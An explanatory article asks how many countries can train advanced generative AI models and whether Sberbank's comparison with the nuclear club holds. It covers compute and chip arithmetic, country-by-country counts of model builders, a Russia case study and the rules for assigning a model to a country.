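# How many countries can build advanced generative AI, and does the comparison with the nuclear club hold?

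## What is the nuclear club, and why is AI compared with it?

The "nuclear club" is an informal name for the nine states that have nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, a Russian bank that also develops AI, told Reuters that a similar club was emerging, made up of countries with their own large language models. These are AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that take in text and produce text. Vedyakhin counted seven countries in this club and called Russia's membership an achievement.

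He defined membership strictly. According to the fullest version of the interview, The Kathmandu Post's *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*, he wanted Russia to have two or three original models, not "retrained foreign models", because Russian rules forbid uploading confidential information into a foreign model. He estimated that the United States and China were six to nine months ahead of the other members. He thought a country starting now would find it "extremely costly, almost impossible" to join.

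The comparison is vaguer about how much power membership brings. In the Kathmandu Post's version, AI confers influence on a par with nuclear *technology*. An earlier version of the same story, Bryanski's *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*, refers to nuclear *weapons* instead. Those are very different clubs, since about thirty countries run nuclear power stations and nobody thinks that this makes them dominant powers.

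Vedyakhin also has a commercial interest in the club staying closed, because Sberbank supplies countries outside it. By June 2026 the bank was offering "sovereign AI" to countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania that want their own models and cannot afford to develop them, as The Insider's *Сбербанк предлагает странам Глобального Юга «суверенный ИИ», который «соответствует их ценностям»* reports. Russian counts of the club's members also differ. About a year before Vedyakhin said there were seven, a Ghanaian Times report of another interview with him put Russia among ten countries developing national models, and The Insider reports that Vladimir Putin said in 2026 that Russia was one of only three able to create their own. The right number depends on what a model must be able to do to count. Sberbank's estimate of how far Russia trails the leaders has changed too. In October 2026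 its head of generative AI, Anton Frolov, put Russia about six months behind Chinese models and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones, and blamed poor access to advanced chips, according to Фещук (2026), in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*.

### The nine states and the rules around them

Membership of the nuclear club is much easier to settle. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China all tested nuclear devices before 1967, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. Four other countries have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, while North Korea joined and then announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Israel does not officially admit to having an arsenal, though hardly anyone doubts it.

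The limiting factor in building a nuclear bomb is fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, according to Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy. He writes in the magazine Asterisk that knowledge of how a bomb works soon escaped official secrecy. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so an enrichment plant spins uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 slightly, until it reaches the 90 per cent or so that weapon designers prefer. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing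 plant must then dissolve the highly radioactive spent fuel and separate out the plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, could be enough for one bomb. Making even these amounts takes large, expensive plants full of specialised equipment, which inspectors and spies can look for.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The IAEA does the checking. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors keep accounts of the material and verify that none has gone missing. A state can cheat by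 leaving things out of its declaration, and in the 1990s the agency discovered that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had done roughly that. It responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in the states that have volunteered for it (about 140, by Robichaud's count). Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's test in 1974 and agreed voluntary guidelines on what to sell, to whom and on what conditions.

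The treaty still lets a country get close to building a weapon. Members may enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for civilian purposes, and a country that does both has done much of the work needed for a bomb. Specialists say such a country has nuclear latency, meaning it could build a bomb fairly soon if it decided to. Robichaud puts about two dozen countries in that position. Many countries besides the nine that have nuclear weapons probably could have built them too, but chose not to.

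### How a developer makes a large model

Training accounts for most of the cost of joining Vedyakhin's club. A developer starts with a neural network, which is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast collection of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). During pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software then adjusts each number slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The final numbers are the model's weights, and they determine everything the model can do.

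As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6ND basic arithmetical steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a good AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would take about 500 years to train the model, and a developer who wants it in a month needs around 6,000 chips. The strongest models take far more. People in the field use the word "compute" for both the calculations and the chips that perform them.

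Pre-training produces a model that continues text fluently but is not much use as an assistant until it is trained further. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it attempt large numbers of tasks and reinforce whatever led to answers that people preferred or that passed an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Anyone who has the weights of a finished model can do more of this later training at a small fraction of the original cost, for instance to improve its Russian. This is what Vedyakhin means by retraining a foreign model, and he refuses to count it because the expensive part of the training was done elsewhere.

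Using a model also requires chips, but far fewer for one user than training did. It doesn't require the training data or the people who built the model. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a pocket drive. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

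A "frontier" model is one at or close to the strongest level publicly available at the time. This standard changes as models improve, whereas the definition of a nuclear explosion does not need updating. A model that led the world in 2023 is nowhere near the frontier now, although it works as well as it did then. Proposals for regulation have had to allow for this. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body whose rules would cover all frontier-class models from any country. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify would need regular updating.

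### Where the comparison came from

People were comparing AI to nuclear technology before ChatGPT existed. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Bill Gates did so in 2019 because he saw both as promising and dangerous. His comparison was about risk, and the question of which countries would have the technology became prominent in 2023, when Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote the lead essay for an issue of the magazine Foreign Policy. The essay was titled "What AI Means for Global Power" in print and *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023) online and at CNAS.

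Scharre wrote that AI had until recently spread quickly and almost freely, with open-source models available to anyone. Large models had begun to change this, since only big technology companies could afford the hardware to train them. He asked whether AI would now concentrate power in a few hands, as nuclear weapons had, or become as widespread as smartphones, but he left the question open. Foreign Policy's introduction to the issue leaned further towards the nuclear comparison and predicted a race for the materials used in computing hardware, similar to the earlier race between nuclear powers.

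The call for a nuclear-style regulator dates from the same spring. In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. An international authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, while smaller projects would be exempt. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable. Yet they also argued against trying to stop the technology, partly because it was getting cheaper to build every year and the number of actors building it was "rapidly increasing". If that is right, inspectors would have a growing number of sites to monitor.

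Hassabis took up the idea that October, more tentatively. In remarks to The Guardian reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he proposed starting with a scientific panel like the one that reports on climate change, then creating an international research laboratory modelled on CERN, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. His July 2026 plan instead proposes a body that resembles FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight, and would answer to the US government. Altman has stayed closer to the original idea, though he wants international inspection without an exclusive club controlling the technology. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, NDTV reports, he again said that the world may need something like the IAEA, but also warned that centralising AI in one company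 or country "could lead to ruin".

Robichaud doubts that the IAEA's inspection model transfers so easily to AI. He notes that the agency can do its job because there is broad agreement on what safe civilian nuclear activity looks like and on which activities bring a state closer to a bomb. He saw no such agreement on AI, and separating military from peaceful uses would not help much, since many researchers worry just as much about civilian systems that do not do what their makers intended. The IAEA also took a long time to create. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* recounts that the agency followed only in 1957 and that the NPT came into force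 in 1970.

Writers have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and dozens of other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear analogy has "won out" and is now "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. She supports this with examples rather than a count. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, referring to the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. In 2025, the US energy secretary described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Others look to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for lessons in restraint.

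In the same month, Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) also reported the comparison, this time from a candidate to lead the United Nations. Daalder's *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* reports a similar view from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei has written that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft or cars, which inspection and engineering standards can keep tolerably safe, and more like weaponizable nuclear material. Daalder thinks governments should take him at his word and control AI as they control nuclear technology. Daalder's title also points to a problem with talking about a club of *countries*. Governments built the bomb and still own every warhead, whereas companies build nearly all the leading AI models, so a country belongs to the AI club because a company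 on its territory builds such models.

### Three claims in one

The same comparison thus supports a race to build and a treaty to hold back, which is a sign that people mean different things by it. Three separate claims tend to travel together:

1. Few countries can build advanced AI.
2. Those that can build it are able to limit its spread to the rest.
3. Having it gives a country decisive power over those without it.

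For nuclear weapons it is seldom necessary to pull these apart. The states that have warheads are the states that built them, because nobody sells warheads, and even a small arsenal changes how every other government behaves. (The claim that few *can* build needs some care even here, given the two dozen latent states.)

With other technologies, a country can easily have the product without being able to build it. Only a handful of countries can build a large passenger jet, but the rest are not at their mercy, since any airline with the money can buy one. AI could separate building from having even further. Suppose that only two countries could ever train a frontier model, and that a developer in one of them then published the weights. Everyone with enough chips would have the model, whereas no nuclear state has ever made its warheads freely available. Such a release is plausible, since Vedyakhin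 himself said that Sberbank planned to release some of its latest models as open source.

People who use the analogy don't all rely on the same claims. Vedyakhin needs only few builders and a large prize, and has no interest in limiting the spread. Altman and his colleagues needed a way to limit or at least supervise the spread, which they proposed to do by tracking compute, and they expected the number of builders to grow. The AI Frontiers article, a 2025 critique of the whole framework, hardly disputes that few hold the most advanced expertise for now, but it does dispute the other two claims. It argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that chips come closest but controls on them can be evaded. Others think chips are easier to control than the article suggests.

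The article's remaining objection is that AI's value depends on how well it performs, so there may be no single threshold to cross, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not, and "even the oldest and least sophisticated nuclear weapon" changes its position in the world. The article allows one exception: a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead. In 2023, Altman and his co-authors thought it conceivable that AI systems would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. Much of the disagreement over whether AI confers power comparable to nuclear weapons depends on whether one expects such systems, and whether whoever builds them first could stay ahead.

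## How many countries can build advanced generative AI?

The United States and China train models at the frontier, though on a strict reading only the United States does. At least eleven countries have a developer that has trained a large language model from scratch. Probably several dozen more have developers who take a foreign model and train it further, and almost any country can run a model that someone else has published. Vedyakhin's figure of seven is therefore too high for the number of countries at the frontier and too low for the number that have trained a model from scratch.

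### The frontier

The research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

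Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on 19 May 2026, is an example of this lag. Epoch AI gives it 153.2 points, about the same as the 153.4 it gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Alibaba was about six months behind. By the time Qwen3.7-Max came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.3. These estimates have wide margins (roughly 151 to 160 for the Alibaba model and 158 to 170 for OpenAI's), so the true lag could be some months longer or shorter.

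Whether China counts as a frontier builder depends on how small its gap with the United States must be. Six or seven months is short, and no third country's own companies come near that, so two countries seems the fairer count. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, put the American lead at only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, but percentages make the lead look smaller than it is because scores of this kind have no natural zero. The eight points between Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 Pro are also only about 5 per cent, yet Epoch AI likens a gap of eight points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

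No developer keeps the lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second in *Comparison of Models*, published by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. A country whose developers stopped training new models would drop out of the frontier group within about a year.

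Some lawmakers and researchers set the threshold by compute instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require about 10,000 good chips for a month. Epoch AI estimates that the American models Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) and GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵) exceeded this threshold, so at least two countries have crossed it. Crossing it is no longer rare among companies. Longterm Wiki, which collects Epoch's figures, counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025.

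However, compute is a poor test of membership. Epoch labels all three of those estimates "speculative" because the leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. The threshold also separates models with similar scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, falls just below it at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but scores almost the same as GPT-5 (149.7 against 150.0), which took nearly seven times as much compute. DeepSeek released its model eight months after GPT-5 and had learned to use compute more efficiently.

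Epoch also tracks models above a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, and Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts them by country. Training such a model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and about 100 good chips could do it in a month. Nearly any government could pay for that, so the count mostly measures which countries have chosen to train one.

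### Builders behind the frontier

Developers in some countries have trained large models themselves, using well over 10²³ FLOP but far less compute than frontier models. The closest to an official count is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's list of "notable" models. It counts 50 such models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

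These figures are more useful for showing concentration than for counting countries. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts. Stanford's chart covers only selected places, so a country's absence does not mean it produced no notable models. The totals also change as Epoch adds models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web version of the same chapter, gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. South Korea ranks third in large part because LG's research arm produced four notable models that year.

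Test scores show more clearly how far behind these countries are. The current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine evaluations. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the total (Raschka, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026). France's best model, Mistral Large 4, scores 26 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). It does best at office work and worst at science.

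Other countries' models trail much further. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, released A.X-K2 in August 2026. Despite its 692 billion weights, the model scores only 9 in Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2*, where the median for open-weight models of similar size is 23. Command A+, from Canada's Cohere, scores 6 in Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) may be doing better. K2 Horizon, which a state-backed university institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2026, scored 31 in Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, well above the median of 18 for similar models.

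That 31 probably comes from an earlier version of the index, so it does not show that the UAE is ahead of France. Artificial Analysis changes the tests as models improve, which can change a model's score drastically. Command A+ had 13 points in *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+*, which uses an older version of the index, and has 6 now. Raschka adds that the tasks are mainly in English. The index may therefore understate the abilities of a model intended for Korean or Arabic speakers, though hardly by enough to explain a gap between 9 and 65.

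The table lists a strong recent model for each country except India, Switzerland, Israel and Japan, for which it lists a well-known model that may not be the newest.

| Country | Developer | Model | Date | Trained from scratch? | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | By Nov 2026 | Yes | None (scores 65) |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Yes | About 6 months at release, from Epoch AI scores |
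| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (US-owned) | Gemini 4 Carbon | By Nov 2026 | Yes | Very small, if the model counts as British |
| France | Mistral AI | Mistral Large 4 | By Nov 2026 | Yes | Scores 26 |
| UAE | Institute of Foundation Models | K2 Horizon 375B | Sept 2026 | Yes | Scored 31, probably on an older index |
| South Korea | SK Telecom | A.X-K2 | Aug 2026 | Yes, according to the company | Scores 9 |
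| Canada | Cohere | Command A+ | May 2026 | Yes | Scores 6 |
| Russia | Sber | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | Yes, according to the company | 12 months by Sber's estimate, probably more |
| India | Sarvam AI | Sarvam-105B | Feb 2026 | Yes | Well behind |
| Switzerland | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre | Apertus 70B | Sept 2025 | Yes | Well behind |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Jamba Large 1.7 | July 2025 | Yes | Well behind |
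| Japan | National Institute of Informatics | LLM-jp-3 172B | Dec 2024 | Yes | Well behind |

That makes eleven countries, nine of them behind the frontier, not counting the United Kingdom, whose case is disputed. Eleven is a minimum, because developers in Spain, Germany and Saudi Arabia have also trained models from scratch, mostly smaller ones, and there is no agreed size at which a model counts as large. A country doesn't need a giant technology company to make the list. Two Swiss universities and a public computing centre trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

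South Korea shows how quickly a willing government can add to the list. SK Telecom built A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X-K2, for a government project to create a "Sovereign AI Foundation Model" (SK Telecom, 2025). It used about 1,000 chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Elite Team's AI Model Surpasses DeepSeek*. Several other Korean developers, including LG, Naver, Upstage and KT, have models in the Artificial Analysis rankings (Star News Korea, 2026). South Korea therefore has many developers, but their models are far behind the best. Artificial Analysis seems to take a similar view of countries in the middle of the field. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk about the Artificial Analysis index, describes the United States and China as dominant and France, South Korea and the UAE as notable contributors. Australia, a rich country with good universities,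 is absent.

### Adapting a model and running one

An adapter skips the expensive step of training a model from scratch. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, started training its Alice AI model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B instead of from random numbers. According to Yandex's documentation, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), a full training cycle takes an order of magnitude less time this way. To get models that handle their own languages well, a Bulgarian institute started from Google's Gemma models, and a Greek institute and a group of Latin American institutions led from Chile started from Meta's Llama.

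Any count of the countries in this category is a guess, but several dozen seems a safe estimate, and the number could be over a hundred if student projects count. Anyone with a few dozen chips and some competent engineers can adapt an open-weight model, and a university department can adapt a small one with fewer chips. Adapting a strong Chinese model may also produce a better product than building a model from scratch, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only about four months in 2026.

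Running a finished model takes even less. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion weights, and Sber's instructions show how to run it on eight chips, which fit in a single server. Almost every country has, or could buy or rent, such a server. It could serve some users, though a national service would need many servers. Companies that build their own models also run models from other developers. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, among the eleven models that France's Mistral offers its customers.

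### The overlap with the nuclear nine

Six of the nine nuclear states are also builders: the United States and China at the frontier, and France, Russia, India and Israel behind it. The United Kingdom would be a seventh, also at the frontier, if Google DeepMind's models counted as British. The other two, Pakistan and North Korea, are not known to have trained a large model from scratch. South Korea, Japan, the UAE, Canada and Switzerland have trained large models but have no nuclear weapons, and all five are members of the NPT.

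The overlap is large, but it probably has little to do with similarities between the technologies. Most of the nuclear states are big or rich countries with a long scientific tradition, which tend to be able to do most difficult things. North Korea is an exception. It is one of the poorest countries in the world, and it got the bomb by putting a large share of its resources into one project for decades. Nobody has built a competitive model that way, perhaps because the standard keeps rising. A device like the one the United States tested in 1945 would still make a country a nuclear power, but a model that matched GPT-4 would now be more than three years out of date.

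Countries also rank differently in nuclear weapons and AI. Russia has the world's largest stock of warheads but is far behind the leaders in AI, while South Korea has no warheads and ranks third in Stanford's count of notable models. The AI club is much smaller than the nuclear club if it includes only the two countries at the frontier, but somewhat larger if it includes the eleven or more that have trained their own model.

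### Russia as a test case

Russian officials make bold claims about the country's place in AI, and Sber, as Sberbank now calls itself, publishes enough about its GigaChat models to check some of them. According to a Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint, Vedyakhin said in the interview where he compared AI to a nuclear club that the new GigaChat Ultra Preview was on par with ChatGPT 5.0, which OpenAI had released only three months earlier. That would have been remarkably fast progress. In January of the same year, Dubow (2025) wrote in The Moscow Times that GigaChat's latest version scored 80 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and that American models had done as well more than a year before.

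Sber's claim to have built its own model holds up better. *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, an entry in the software directory SourceForge, describes a model "built from scratch" on 14 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, so it uses just 36 billion of its 702 billion weights for any one token. With N at 36 billion, the 6ND rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025. Training on that scale is a serious undertaking, especially under sanctions, and puts Russia among the builders.

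However, it is still behind the frontier. Sber launched the next version, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, in July 2026 as a tool for coding, mathematics and multi-step tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). In the company's own results, published in Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the model averaged 60.1 across fifteen tests, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. GigaChat did better on some Russian-language tests. On Terminal-Bench 2, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 13.5 and DeepSeek scored 29.2.

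The near-tie with DeepSeek V3.2 is a modest result for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, because by July 2026 the Chinese model was seven months old and DeepSeek had already replaced it. Sber also used the version of DeepSeek V3.2 that answers directly, without reasoning at length first. With that extra reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 scores 146.6 on Epoch's index, slightly below OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. If GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is about as good as DeepSeek V3.2 without the extra reasoning, Russia was at least fifteen months behind the United States in July 2026. This is a rough inference, because Sber and Epoch use different tests, but it suggests a longer lag than the roughly twelve months that Sber's head of generative AI conceded in October 2026, and much longer than the six to nine months that Vedyakhin had given a year before.

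Sber has one set of figures that favours Vedyakhin's claim about GPT-5. In head-to-head comparisons of chat answers, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scores between 63 and 71 against GPT-5, and these numbers look like win rates. But these tests reward an agreeable style as well as a correct answer. The previous version, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, scored only about 38 on each of the two sets of Russian prompts. That version dates from 2026, so in Sber's own tests a newer model than the one Vedyakhin praised lost to GPT-5 in Russian.

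The company's figures also suggest that Sber is weaker at the reinforcement learning that turns a fluent model into a capable agent than at pre-training. On Sber's tests, GigaChat's base model, which has not been through the later stages of training, beats DeepSeek's by a little in general knowledge (72.3 to 71.5) and by more in code (71.9 to 65.6), but the finished GigaChat falls behind on tasks that require many steps. If these results are right, Sber can do pre-training about as well as a good Chinese laboratory could in late 2025.

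There is little evidence from outside the company, and none of it is favourable. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranked 22nd in March 2026 on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark (MERA, *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra*, 2026). Sber belongs to the industry alliance behind MERA, so the result is hard to attribute to hostility or a bias towards English. GigaChat also failed some fairly basic tasks in tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, bne IntelliNews reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes GigaChat and similar Russian projects as niche products.

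Vedyakhin has become more modest. When he offered Sber's technology to developing countries in June 2026, he said that it would at first be "slower and not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek" (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*). Politicians still make bolder claims. Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the information policy committee of Russia's lower house, told the chamber in July that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race. It is hard to find a threshold that yields this list, because Russia's models are not at the frontier, and if a home-grown model is enough, France, South Korea and several other countries also qualify.

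Russia also falls short of Vedyakhin's own standard of two or three original models. Novaya Gazeta Europe examined five Russian model families and concluded that four, from Yandex, T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries, were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The exception was GigaChat, whose developers have acknowledged taking inspiration from DeepSeek's design. Borrowing a published design is normal practice everywhere and is quite different from borrowing weights, so GigaChat still counts as an original model.

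The country's first federal AI law, which Putin signed in July 2026, allows both. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, a "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A "national" model may contain foreign components if their licences are open, which seems to suit models like Yandex's. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a check for conformity with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The detailed rules on which models qualify take effect only in March 2027. In comments on the draft, the state oil company Rosneft doubted that developers could create either kind, according to *Inside Russia’s “Sovereign AI” Plan* (2026) by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, which cites The Moscow Times.

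Sber now wants to export this sovereignty, but the Atlantic Council article questions what a buyer would own. A foreign government might receive a copy of the model to modify and run on its own machines, or only access to a service in Russia. The law does not specify which, or who would control updates, content filters and customer data. Sber's supply chain adds another dependency, since its chief executive said in Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) that it hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. A country that bought "sovereign AI" from Sber would not become a builder, though it could become an adapter rather than just a customer if it received the model's weights.

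### Whose model is it?

Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone, one to academia alone, and most of the rest to collaborations between the two. Any count by country therefore needs a rule for assigning each company's models to a country, and the total depends on the rule chosen.

The most important case is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Demis Hassabis and colleagues founded it there as a British company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models as American. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so one model can count for several countries. But its ranking of organisations puts DeepMind's work under Google. The United Kingdom ends up with one notable model for 2025, while Google has twelve.

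It makes sense to go by ownership because DeepMind's parent company decides what the lab trains and whether to release it, pays for the chips, and answers to the American government. If the United States and Britain fell out, Britain would have many of the people who know how to make Gemini, but quite possibly neither the weights nor the hardware to train a successor. Location still matters, because those people would give Britain a better start than almost any other middle power has, and British law applies to work done in London.

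The nuclear club has a milder version of the same problem. Britain's submarines carry American-made Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, yet hardly anyone disputes that Britain is a nuclear power. The warheads are British, and the prime minister alone can order their use. No British official has comparable authority over Gemini, so leaving the United Kingdom out of the frontier group seems right, if a little harsh.

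The Institute of Foundation Models, which made K2 Horizon, belongs to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, but it also works from Silicon Valley and Paris, according to the technology site tbreak. In January 2026, the institute, the Emirati company G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras jointly announced an earlier model, K2 Think V2, as "fully sovereign" (MBZUAI, 2026). The university owns the model, so the UAE belongs in the table under the same rule that keeps DeepMind from counting as British. It is much less clear how much of the work the institute could do from Abu Dhabi alone.

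No country would qualify as a builder if the rule required independence from foreign suppliers. Russia's GigaChat needs foreign chips, but so does nearly every other model, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips, including those that American firms design. Taiwan itself has no frontier developer. A workable rule has to allow some dependence, and the most natural one is based on who trained the model's weights. A country counts as a builder if it hosts a developer that no foreign company owns and that has trained a large model from random initial weights. The table follows this rule and includes the United Kingdom only to show what the rule leaves out.

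Even with a rule for nationality, no single event shows that a country can build advanced generative AI. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and North Korea did so in 2006, instruments in other countries detected the explosions, which largely settled whether those countries could build one. Israel, which has never acknowledged a test, is the exception among the nine nuclear-armed countries. An AI developer announces a model and publishes scores, often on tests of its own choosing, and may have trained the model with those tests in mind. Independent testers can correct for some of this, but only for models they can access. Epoch AI warns that its list may miss proprietary and secretive models, and a government that trained one for its intelligence services would have no reason to announce it.

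## How far do chips, money and electricity limit who can train a large model?

SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on about 1,000 chips, which most governments and many companies could afford. A frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for the final training run, and its developer needs many more to prepare for that run and to serve users afterwards. Chips, money and electricity therefore do little to stop a country from training a large model of its own, but they prevent nearly every country from training a frontier model.

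### From compute to chips

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, because each token requires about six operations per weight. Two are the multiplication and addition used to make a prediction, and about four more are needed to calculate how much the weight contributed to the error in that prediction.

To turn compute into chips, divide it by what one chip can do in the time available:

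chips needed = training compute ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds available)

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a large training run that gets 40 per cent of their advertised speed is doing quite well.

A model that uses 2 trillion weights per token and trains on 42 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (4.2 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it could perform 8.64 × 10²¹ in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A developer that allows 100 days for the run would therefore need about 58,000 chips.

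Nvidia's B300 chip runs at roughly this speed, and a Meta data centre at Eagle Mountain, Utah, has about as many of them as the example needs. Globaïa (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data on such sites, lists 59,906 chips there, drawing 133 megawatts, and a capital cost of $5.0 billion. At the same ratios, the example's 58,000 chips would draw about 130 megawatts and cost $4.9 billion, including the building. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the power, according to Epoch AI, so the site would need a connection of 155 to 195 megawatts.

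The cost figures are only a rough guide. Many sites in the data, both American and Chinese, come to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI evidently calculates the cost from the power and does not know what each owner paid.

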